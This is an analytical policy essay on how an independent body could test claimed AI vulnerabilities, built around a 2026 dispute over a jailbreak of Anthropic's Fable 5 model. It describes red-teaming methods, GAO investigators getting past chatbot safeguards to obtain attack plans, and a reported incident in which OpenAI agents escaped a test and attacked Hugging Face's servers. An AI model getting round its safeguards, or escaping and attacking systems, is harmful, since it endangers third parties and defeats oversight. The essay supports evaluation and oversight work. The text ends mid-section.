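# An independent technical body to test claimed AI vulnerabilities: how it could work and what other safety regimes show

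## What happened when the US government said an AI model was too dangerous to stay online?

An independent technical body for AI vulnerabilities would be a standing organisation that tests claims by governments, companies or researchers that an AI model, or the protections around it, pose a serious threat, and reports what it finds. Governments already rely on similar testers for aircraft, medical devices and chemical weapons. Nobody had this job for AI in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted two models from the San Francisco company Anthropic, and the company responded by switching both off for every customer worldwide.

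Officials believed researchers had found a way past the protections on one of the models, and that this threatened national security. Anthropic thought the finding was minor. The public version of the model was offline for almost three weeks. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

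### The models and their safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards (the training, filters, access limits and monitoring that developers use to prevent misuse). Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public. It offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which chosen organisations use the model to find and repair software flaws. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme in early June (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). Anthropic says the underlying model is better than every other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities (flaws through which attackers enter a system). The case for selling it to the public therefore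 depended on the safeguards.

Fable 5's safeguards relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content and sometimes block harmless content. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic's engineers allowed for these errors by also blocking some requests that are probably harmless, so that anyone who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches only harmless tasks. Anthropic calls this extra band of blocked requests the safety margin. It made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, so users had more harmless requests refused.

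A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of prohibited behaviour with one technique, while a narrow one unblocks little, sometimes only a single kind of answer. Anthropic also uses a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which gets past a classifier but only into the safety margin, which covers tasks unlikely to do harm. Most of the technical argument in June was about whether the finding was a minor jailbreak.

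Developers look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means having people attack a system before real attackers do. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the company's own staff, the US government, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government testing body) and several private organisations spent thousands of hours red-teaming the model before its release, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. But UK AISI's red-team lead, Xander Davies, wrote on 9 June that his team had made "substantial progress" towards one. He added, in posts quoted in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), that the team needed only a few hours of access to get malicious answers to single questions. After two more days of work, the jailbreak could sometimes get the model to take several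 malicious steps with software tools. Both accounts can be true, but Anthropic's alone makes the safeguards seem more effective than they were.

How much this matters depends on what attackers can already do. Capability gain, or uplift, is what someone can do with the jailbroken model beyond what other available tools allow. Those tools are the baseline, and they include open-weight models, which no developer or government can recall because anyone can download and run their parameters. To measure the gain fairly, a tester needs a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, run the same way on every model. In June 2026 the industry had no agreed way to judge a jailbreak, but Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a severity scale.

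### From a phone call to a shutdown

Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were already poor. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. The company and the administration then quarrelled over who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that officials had approved. The administration suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had cut off a telecommunications firm quickly once the government asked. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. The administration therefore already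 had export controls in mind when it learned of the jailbreak, so it is hard to know how much the technical finding alone influenced its decision.

The finding came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Its researchers were stress-testing Fable 5 in the week of its release when they found a jailbreak that, by their account, gave users access to information useful in a cyberattack. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and said that the cyber capabilities of all the leading laboratories' models worried him. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. Nolan cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked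 Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but gives no details of what they had found.

The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours, starting early in the day, trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, cited a "national security threat" without further details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

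Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the formal directive in a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. The Washington Examiner reported in *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* that President Trump had approved the restriction. Anthropic now needed government approval before letting any foreign national use either model, including people living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Under the US "deemed export" standard, giving a foreigner access inside the country counts as exporting. Lawyers disputed whether export law extends this far. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone and kept its other models running. Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that evening to check for the cut-off and lost access at 9:59 p.m.

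### Two accounts of one finding

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the fullest official account the next day. According to Sacks, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak of the guardrails that separate the consumer model from the full cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Amodei refused, Sacks said, and the administration "reluctantly" imposed the controls, hoping to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. Sacks denied any link with the earlier disputes.

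Other officials said Anthropic would not engage. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who summed up the company's opening position as "no, we're not going to do anything". Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to honour Executive Order 14409, the president's 2 June order on AI and cybersecurity.

The government had reason to worry. Anthropic had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release. If only safeguards kept the public from that capability, a hole in them was alarming, and officials could not know at the time who else had found it. *AISN #75*, a newsletter on AI risk from the Center for AI Safety, says that if people can easily jailbreak the safeguards, Fable 5 could pose risks so large that governments would step in if another technology posed them. Officials also answered the complaint that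 they had singled out one company, telling Axios that no other model on the market exceeded the bar Mythos had set.

All of this also assumes that Amazon's technique gave access to Mythos-level capabilities, and not just to some of the harmless capabilities around them. Sacks took this for granted when he argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor.

Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though Nolan notes that the evidence for the suspicion was unclear. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion was right, the case for acting quickly was much stronger than the published arguments suggest. Confirming it would take usage logs and intelligence, since comparing models could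 not show whether the group had used the jailbreak.

Anthropic gave a very different account in its statement of 12 June. It wrote that the government had supplied only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak and that Lutnick's letter contained no specifics. Anthropic said its staff had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find the same ones without a jailbreak. "Verbal evidence" refers only to what the government supplied. Anthropic also had a written report that it took to be the basis for the directive, and Amazon had contacted the company before the government did. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had never refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic also says that the government explicitly approved the release.

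The two sides agree that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen when it released the model. An official complained about this, and Anthropic had said at launch that it suspected no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant. It planned to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to catch misuse through monitoring, for which it required customers to accept 30-day data retention. Its main objection was therefore that if a narrow jailbreak were grounds for a recall across the industry, new releases would essentially stop.

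A rival model's history lends this some support. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. GPT-5.5 was still publicly available in June. The officials replied that GPT-5.5 is a weaker model, so jailbreaking it matters less. That seems reasonable, but it supports their position only if Amazon's technique elicited something that GPT-5.5 cannot do.

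### What outside experts made of it

Katie Moussouris was one of very few outsiders who had read Amazon's report. Anthropic gave it to her and asked for her opinion. She is chief executive of Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws. She also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, so she had ties to both Anthropic and the government.

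Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers took open-source code with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, plus new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, an older and weaker Claude model, to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then made a different request, one that programmers make every day, and through several manual steps turned the output into scripts that test whether a repair works. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. She also thought that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

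She gave the Washington Examiner a slightly different account, describing researchers who were trying to get past the guardrails to the underlying Mythos model, and test scripts that someone could turn into a proof of concept, meaning code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. The two descriptions are compatible, since the same output helps a defender and, with more work, an attacker. She also stressed that the researchers had used only known or planted flaws and had found no new ones. This makes the report less alarming, but it also limits how reassuring the report can be, because a test on known flaws cannot show what the same technique would find in code that nobody has examined.

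On Sunday 14 June, security professionals led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as SC Media reported. More than 40 people had signed it by that evening, and nearly 150 within days. The signatories asked the government to lift the controls, which they said took the best tools away from defenders and did nothing about a real risk. They said GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, and Chinese models such as Kimi K2.7 could do what had alarmed officials. They also said Fable 5's guardrails were so strict that security workers had joked about them on launch day.

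In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that Fable 5 could write proofs of concept, but only the Mythos models could turn those into fully autonomous attack chains, in which the software carries an intrusion from one stage to the next by itself. Stamos also said that Fable 5 could not take the whole Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) and find every security flaw in it, and that Amazon was not claiming it could. People familiar with Amazon's concerns gave a consistent account in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, saying the concerns centred on proofs of concept.

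The letter is weaker evidence than its number of signatories might lead readers to think. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had signed it without reading the paper. They gave expert opinions on what models can generally do and what defenders need, but most could not know exactly what Amazon had obtained.

### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. Herrera and Nolan wrote that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. According to press accounts at the time, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts say no one knows how to build such guardrails.

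On Friday 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The letter, which Wingrove and Metz describe, left Fable 5 restricted. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was therefore back in use a few days before Fable 5, because only the trusted partners would be using it. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned to users worldwide.

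On the day the controls ended, Anthropic reported the results of its own tests, in which many weaker models also found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were among them. In one case, Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. All eight models that Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration: five older or smaller Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7.

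If that is right, the capability gain from what Amazon reported was close to zero. I would not dismiss this evidence, but it comes from a party to the dispute. Anthropic chose the models and ran the tests, and its announcement gives no prompts, numbers of attempts or success rates. The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers got, not what a more determined attacker could get from Fable 5 with the same technique, which was the officials' real fear.

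Haiku 4.5 belongs to Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line of models, so a demonstration it could complete was not difficult. Anyone with Amazon's report could rerun the comparison on publicly available models.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The result is partly evidence against Moussouris's claim that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, but it also partly supports her warning that any attempt would harm defenders. When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, which by Anthropic's own comparison can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. If that comparison is sound, the new classifier made very little difference to what an attacker could do with this technique.

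The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, was the natural source of a second opinion. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". That is Anthropic's paraphrase, and it covers the safeguards as a whole but doesn't address how serious Amazon's finding was. CAISI may have stayed silent for reasons unrelated to the case. Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June, asks the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings.

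### Questions of fact and a question of policy

Several of the open questions are factual, and a neutral tester with Amazon's report and access to the models could have worked on them:

- Does the technique work reliably on code other than Amazon's samples, and how much skill does it take?
- Does it unblock only routine tasks, or can an attacker push it towards the attack chains that set Mythos apart?
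- How often do other available models, including open-weight ones, manage the same tasks under the same conditions?
- Does the new classifier stop variations on the technique as well as the version in the report?

Whether Amodei refused to act is also a factual question, but the answer depends on what people said in phone calls, which laboratory tests can't establish.

Even with perfect measurements, someone would have to make the policy decisions about how much capability gain justifies taking a model away from its users, whether to act before the tests are complete, and how to count the loss to defenders. The parties were closer on this than their dispute suggests. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that on 10 June, two days before the directive, Amodei had called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party". In its protest of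 12 June, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who criticised the directive, told CyberScoop, in *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, that there may be good grounds for restricting exports of frontier models, provided the process is transparent and based on risk. CNAS proposed a standing diagnostic process on the same reasoning, with the government still making the decision but getting a reliable assessment of the threat first.

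## Who tests AI models for governments now, and could any of them have settled the dispute?

Several public bodies already test AI models, and the US government has set up new testing arrangements since June 2026. To settle a dispute like the one over Fable 5, a tester would have to be independent of both the government and the developer and have the authority to rule on a disputed claim. It would also have to be permanent, because nobody can hire staff, agree on methods and obtain access within 90 minutes. Only the European Union's AI Office comes close to meeting all three conditions, and its powers did not begin until August.

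### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director then decides, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models". The order does not define the term, because the classified process is supposed to set the threshold. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to learn why its model met the threshold.

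The order also called for a voluntary framework, which works in three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get early access, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

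None of these steps deals with a jailbreak that someone reports after release, and Fable 5 had been public for three days when the directive arrived. The benchmark rates what a model can do, and everyone already agreed that the underlying model was very capable. The June dispute was about how much of that ability Amazon's technique could get out of a model with safeguards.

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. But the order does not affect agencies' other legal powers, and Commerce used one of those, export control, in June. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company cannot rely on it to challenge a designation. Officials complained in June that Anthropic had failed to honour the order, but the framework was not due for another seven weeks, so it is hard to see which part of the order they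 meant.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the voluntary approach leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that the order provides no new money and does not make clear who should do the technical work of building the benchmark.

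A separate part of the order told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities by 2 July. The White House announced it as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July. It coordinates the search for software flaws, checks any that are found and helps distribute repairs. If Fable 5 found a serious flaw in a widely used program, GOLD EAGLE would be a sensible place to report it, but the order does not give it the job of judging whether a jailbreak of Fable 5 is itself serious. GOLD EAGLE may not last. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the secrecy of these programmes, explains that companies' willingness to share information appears to depend on liability protections in a 2015 law. Those protections lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress has since renewed them only for short periods.

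### The unpublished framework

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework's tests as voluntary assessments of models' offensive cyber abilities before wide release. The White House would not reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

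The large developers have read the government's AI review framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and the right wants the text published.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists the defendants as the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, Commerce and the Treasury. The organisation wanted the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of those taking part, the criteria for choosing trusted partners, and the legal authority for all of it, but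 did not ask for the classified benchmark or its thresholds. One of its arguments, "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify", bears directly on contested claims.

The government replied quickly at first, producing 132 pages of records by mid-September, though Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as "very partly" revealed. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of document. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in those categories. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

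The refusal came with an index describing each document, and this index is the best public evidence of how the arrangement works. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises it. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies, nearly all of them emails, naming the trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest dates from 25 June, so officials were already deciding who could use which model more than a month before they finished the framework.

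The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which protects properly classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Someone may have classified the text later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

Keeping the benchmark itself secret makes sense, because developers could train their models on published test questions and attackers could learn from them. The case for keeping seven pages of procedure secret is weaker, unless they reveal the thresholds. As things stand, a developer disputing a designation might not be allowed to see the threshold behind it, and outsiders could not check whether officials had followed their own procedure.

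### CAISI and its British counterpart

CAISI does the US government's unclassified testing. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI give CAISI access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests. The agreements are also voluntary, and CAISI has no power to make a company hand over a model or anyone act on its results.

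CAISI can test open-weight models without permission, and in September 2025 it published a comparison of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with American ones, including how each responded to jailbreaking. A similar comparison would have done much to answer the factual questions in June.

CAISI belongs to the department run by Howard Lutnick, who signed the directive, so its staff would have been checking their own Secretary's decision. At the time, according to reports that Senator Budd raised with the White House, they were under orders to stop publishing test findings. Executive Order 14409 does not name CAISI, and requires only that the officials building the benchmark consult NIST.

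UK AISI is further from the dispute. It is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it tests models for dangerous capabilities and tries to break their safeguards. Developers give it access voluntarily, often before release. It publishes some of its findings and shares others only with the developer or the government. It isn't a regulator, and no British law lets it demand access to a model or restrict one.

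In June, UK AISI had two advantages over CAISI. It did not answer to the Trump administration, and its red-team lead had already shown that he would publicly report weaknesses in Fable 5. But the directive's restriction on foreign nationals would have covered British government testers too, so UK AISI could have retested Fable 5 only with the Commerce Department's permission.

### What the EU AI Office can demand

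The European Commission's AI Office has legal powers that the American and British testers lack. The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which pose "systemic risk". To investigate such risks, the Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a model through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

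The Act also comes close to providing a formal route for a claim. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The panel has to describe the facts and give its reasons, whereas Anthropic said the letter it received contained no specifics. If the Office's evaluation then raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission must hear the developer before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

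These powers would not have helped in June, because they applied only from 2 August 2026. They also cover only the EU market. A European finding that Amazon's jailbreak was minor would have had no legal effect on a US export control, and American officials seem unlikely to have deferred to it on national security. The Office also enforces the Act against developers, so in a dispute about its own decisions it would be a party rather than a neutral referee. The Act doesn't require it to publish its test results, which would make it hard for outsiders to repeat the tests.

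### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress, so it is independent of both the administration and the developers. In spring 2026 its investigators tested four chatbots without telling the companies, and GAO released the results on 18 November.

Bot Mutiny's *GAO* (2026) describes how GAO designed the tests. After talking to experts, the investigators chose two scenarios, a bomb attack meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm. They used statistics from April to identify the four most used platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned each platform a scenario and a letter from A to D, and GAO presented the results by letter.

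All four platforms produced attack plans that GAO judged feasible, each in less than 12 hours. Two gave information for building and detonating a bomb, and two for attacking the grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. The plans included specific targets, times and methods. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the platforms' safeguards reacted by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past them every time with common techniques. The investigators used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans would work.

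GAO's results give some support to Anthropic's argument in June that jailbreaks affect the whole industry. They provide little evidence about the particular jailbreak that Amazon found, because GAO tested physical attacks, not hacking, and did so before Anthropic released Fable 5. GAO tried only one scenario on each platform, so the results cannot rank the four platforms, and four successes are too few to estimate reliably how often an attempt would succeed.

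GAO also acknowledged that the information was not new. The platforms combined it into workable plans within hours, a task that GAO says would otherwise take weeks or months. If that is right, the capability gain was a large saving of time. To measure it properly, GAO would have needed a comparison group attempting the same task without a chatbot, and its published findings report no such group.

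Covert testing had the advantage that GAO did not need anyone's permission. But covert investigators can test only what an ordinary customer can reach, so they could not have examined Fable 5 after Anthropic switched it off, or Mythos 5 at all. GAO was also slow, taking around half a year from the tests to publication, while the June restrictions lasted less than three weeks.

GAO's findings on AI do not bind anyone, but Congress has given it a role much like a judge's in disputes over federal contracts. Companies that lose a contract can protest to GAO, which has 100 days to decide the case. Its decisions in these cases are formally only recommendations, but agencies nearly always follow them.

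### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's name for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (which the White House now lists under its parent company, SpaceX). Amazon is not among them. The signatories promised internal controls, an internal safety team, outside audits and board oversight. These commitments are voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

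A task force called the Super Intelligence Force oversees the work, with the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, as its chair. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that in October it told AI companies to report incidents. On 3 December it met the six signatories and agreed the accord's first deadlines, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

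| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum standards for those controls into force, and try to convene a committee of independent board members to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

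The outside auditors are the part of the accord most relevant to a contested claim, and they would be better than no outside scrutiny. But the companies choose and hire them, and the accord sets no date by which they must finish an audit. They would also be checking for a different problem. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the controls are there to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That concerns models acting on their own, whereas Amazon's researchers were deliberately steering Fable 5. An auditor who already knew a company's safeguards well could still give useful evidence in a dispute, but the government would have little reason to let someone paid by the developer decide it.

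### Who could have settled it in June

| Arrangement | Independent of both sides? | Permanent? | Can it rule on a contested claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA benchmark and framework | No, the government runs both | While the order stands | Only on whether a model is "covered" |
| GOLD EAGLE | No | Uncertain | No |
| CAISI | No, part of Commerce | Yes, but not protected from its own department | No |
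| UK AISI | Yes, but needs both sides' consent for access | Yes, without a statute | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes, unless its own decision is in dispute | Yes, by statute | Yes, for the EU market |
| GAO | Yes | Yes, by statute | No, it reports to Congress |
| Auditors under the accord | No, developers hire them | Voluntary | No |

On 12 June only CAISI, UK AISI and GAO could have tested anything, and once the models were offline only CAISI had a realistic chance of access. It could have rerun Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with eight weaker models, probably within days. But even excellent measurements might not have ended the argument, because Lutnick's own department would have decided whether to publish results that contradicted him, and Anthropic's defenders would have had an obvious reason to distrust results that supported him.

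Outside investigators can work quickly when they have access. Protect Democracy's complaint describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. About six weeks after the incident, they published an analysis that used some 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how around 700 AI agents had taken part in the attack. Six weeks is still roughly twice as long as Fable 5 was offline. The investigation also depended on OpenAI's invitation, and OpenAI agreed that the attack had happened. In June, by contrast, the two sides disagreed about whether there was a serious threat at all, and neither could make the other accept an outside examiner.

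## What would have to be tested to confirm or reject a claimed vulnerability?

Government officials said that a jailbreak of Fable 5 existed, that it gave users Mythos-level capabilities, and that it threatened national security. A tester would have had to check each claim separately, because the jailbreak could have been real without giving anyone those capabilities.

### The parts of a claim

| Part of the claim | What the tester has to find out |
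|---|---|
| Reproduction | Does the technique get past the safeguards when someone else tries it? |
| Generality | Does it work on tasks other than those in the original report? |
| Capability gain | Can the jailbroken model do more than the best tools already available? |
| Practical value | Would the extra capability help a real attacker do harm? |
| Remaining safeguards | Would the attack also get past the developer's other protections? |

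A claim can easily pass the test for reproduction but fail the one for capability gain, because a bypass that works may still give an attacker nothing new. For example, someone might find a wording that gets past a classifier, but only to get an answer that any search engine would give. Anthropic described Amazon's finding similarly, reporting that weaker models could produce the same results.

Expert-level output doesn't prove that a model helps people more than a search engine would. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that Amazon ran on one of its own models before release. In the study, 527 non-experts wrote plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, some with the model and some with only a search engine. Experts rated the model's instruction as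 expert-level or better for 19% to 69% of the plans, depending on the type of weapon. But the model improved the plans enough to meet the researchers' standard for a material gain only for radiological weapons.

Practical value is the hardest part to test, because an attack takes many steps and extra skill at one of them may not matter. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argue that AI's main danger in hacking is that it could greatly reduce the time, money or expertise needed for the most demanding stages of an attack. They look for these bottlenecks and propose measuring how far a model reduces what each one requires.

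A made-up example shows why bottlenecks matter. Suppose an attack has three easy steps and one hard one, and an attacker who reaches a step has a 90% chance of completing it if it is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. The whole attack succeeds about 7% of the time. A jailbreak that makes one easy step certain raises this to only 8%, while one that lifts the hard step to 60% raises it to 44%. Nobody has reliable figures like these for real attacks. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, found no consensus on the best way to model such risks, so a technical body would have to rely heavily on expert judgement.

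A claim also has to specify whose abilities the jailbreak improves, and by how much. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, lists the thresholds at which its members consider a model's hacking skills dangerous. Amazon's threshold covers help for a "moderately skilled actor", while Microsoft's highest level covers both low-skilled attackers and well-resourced experts. Several thresholds require a "significant", "meaningful" or "material" gain, but the companies have not agreed on what those words mean.

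To test the remaining safeguards, the body would have to attack the whole product, including the monitoring that looks for suspicious accounts. The Frontier Model Forum considers this more realistic than testing each protection alone. A tester with a special account might never trigger the monitoring, or the developer's staff might ignore an alarm they were expecting. The body should therefore make at least some attempts through ordinary customer accounts without warning the monitoring staff, much as GAO's investigators did.

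### The test protocol

The body could work through a disputed claim in six steps:

1. Freeze the system. The developer preserves the exact version in dispute, including its classifiers, settings and tools. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists updates during a study among the things that can invalidate its results. Anthropic added a new classifier before Fable 5 returned, so anyone who tested the public version in July was testing a different system from the one Amazon had used.
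2. Obtain the original evidence. The claimant hands over the prompts, the outputs, the software that the model examined, and a record of every attempt, including failures. A technique that worked once in 200 attempts is much less worrying than one that works every time. CNAS has recommended that the US government set up a central intake for jailbreak reports, which would make this step faster.
3. Fix the rules. Before running anything, the body writes down the tasks, the scoring, the baseline and the size of gain that would count. Otherwise each side can argue for different rules once it has seen the results.
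4. Reproduce the bypass blind. A team that had no part in the original work follows the claimant's instructions without seeing the outputs that the claimant obtained. The body can add a few sham techniques that do nothing. If the team reports success with those too, its scoring is too generous.
5. Run the same tasks on the jailbroken model, on the same model with its safeguards intact, and on the best available alternatives. Every system gets the same tools, time and number of attempts. Some tasks come from the original report, and the rest are new ones that neither party chose, which shows whether the technique works more generally.
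6. Grade the outputs blind. Staff remove model names and other clues, and experts score the work without knowing which system produced it.

The run with safeguards intact shows whether the technique makes any difference. If the model would have done the task for anyone who asked plainly, there was no bypass. Moussouris's view of the Amazon report was close to this.

Blind grading matters because experts may find an output more impressive if they know it came from a feared model. In the Amazon study, two technical experts and two specialists in how attackers operate graded each plan, and another expert joined them when their scores were too far apart. For hacking tasks, software can check whether a piece of code works, but experts still have to judge how much work it leaves for the attacker. Anthropic notes in its draft method for rating jailbreaks that if a model produces many answers and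 only a few are right, the attacker needs expertise to pick them out, so the capability gain is smaller than the best answer suggests.

### A worked example

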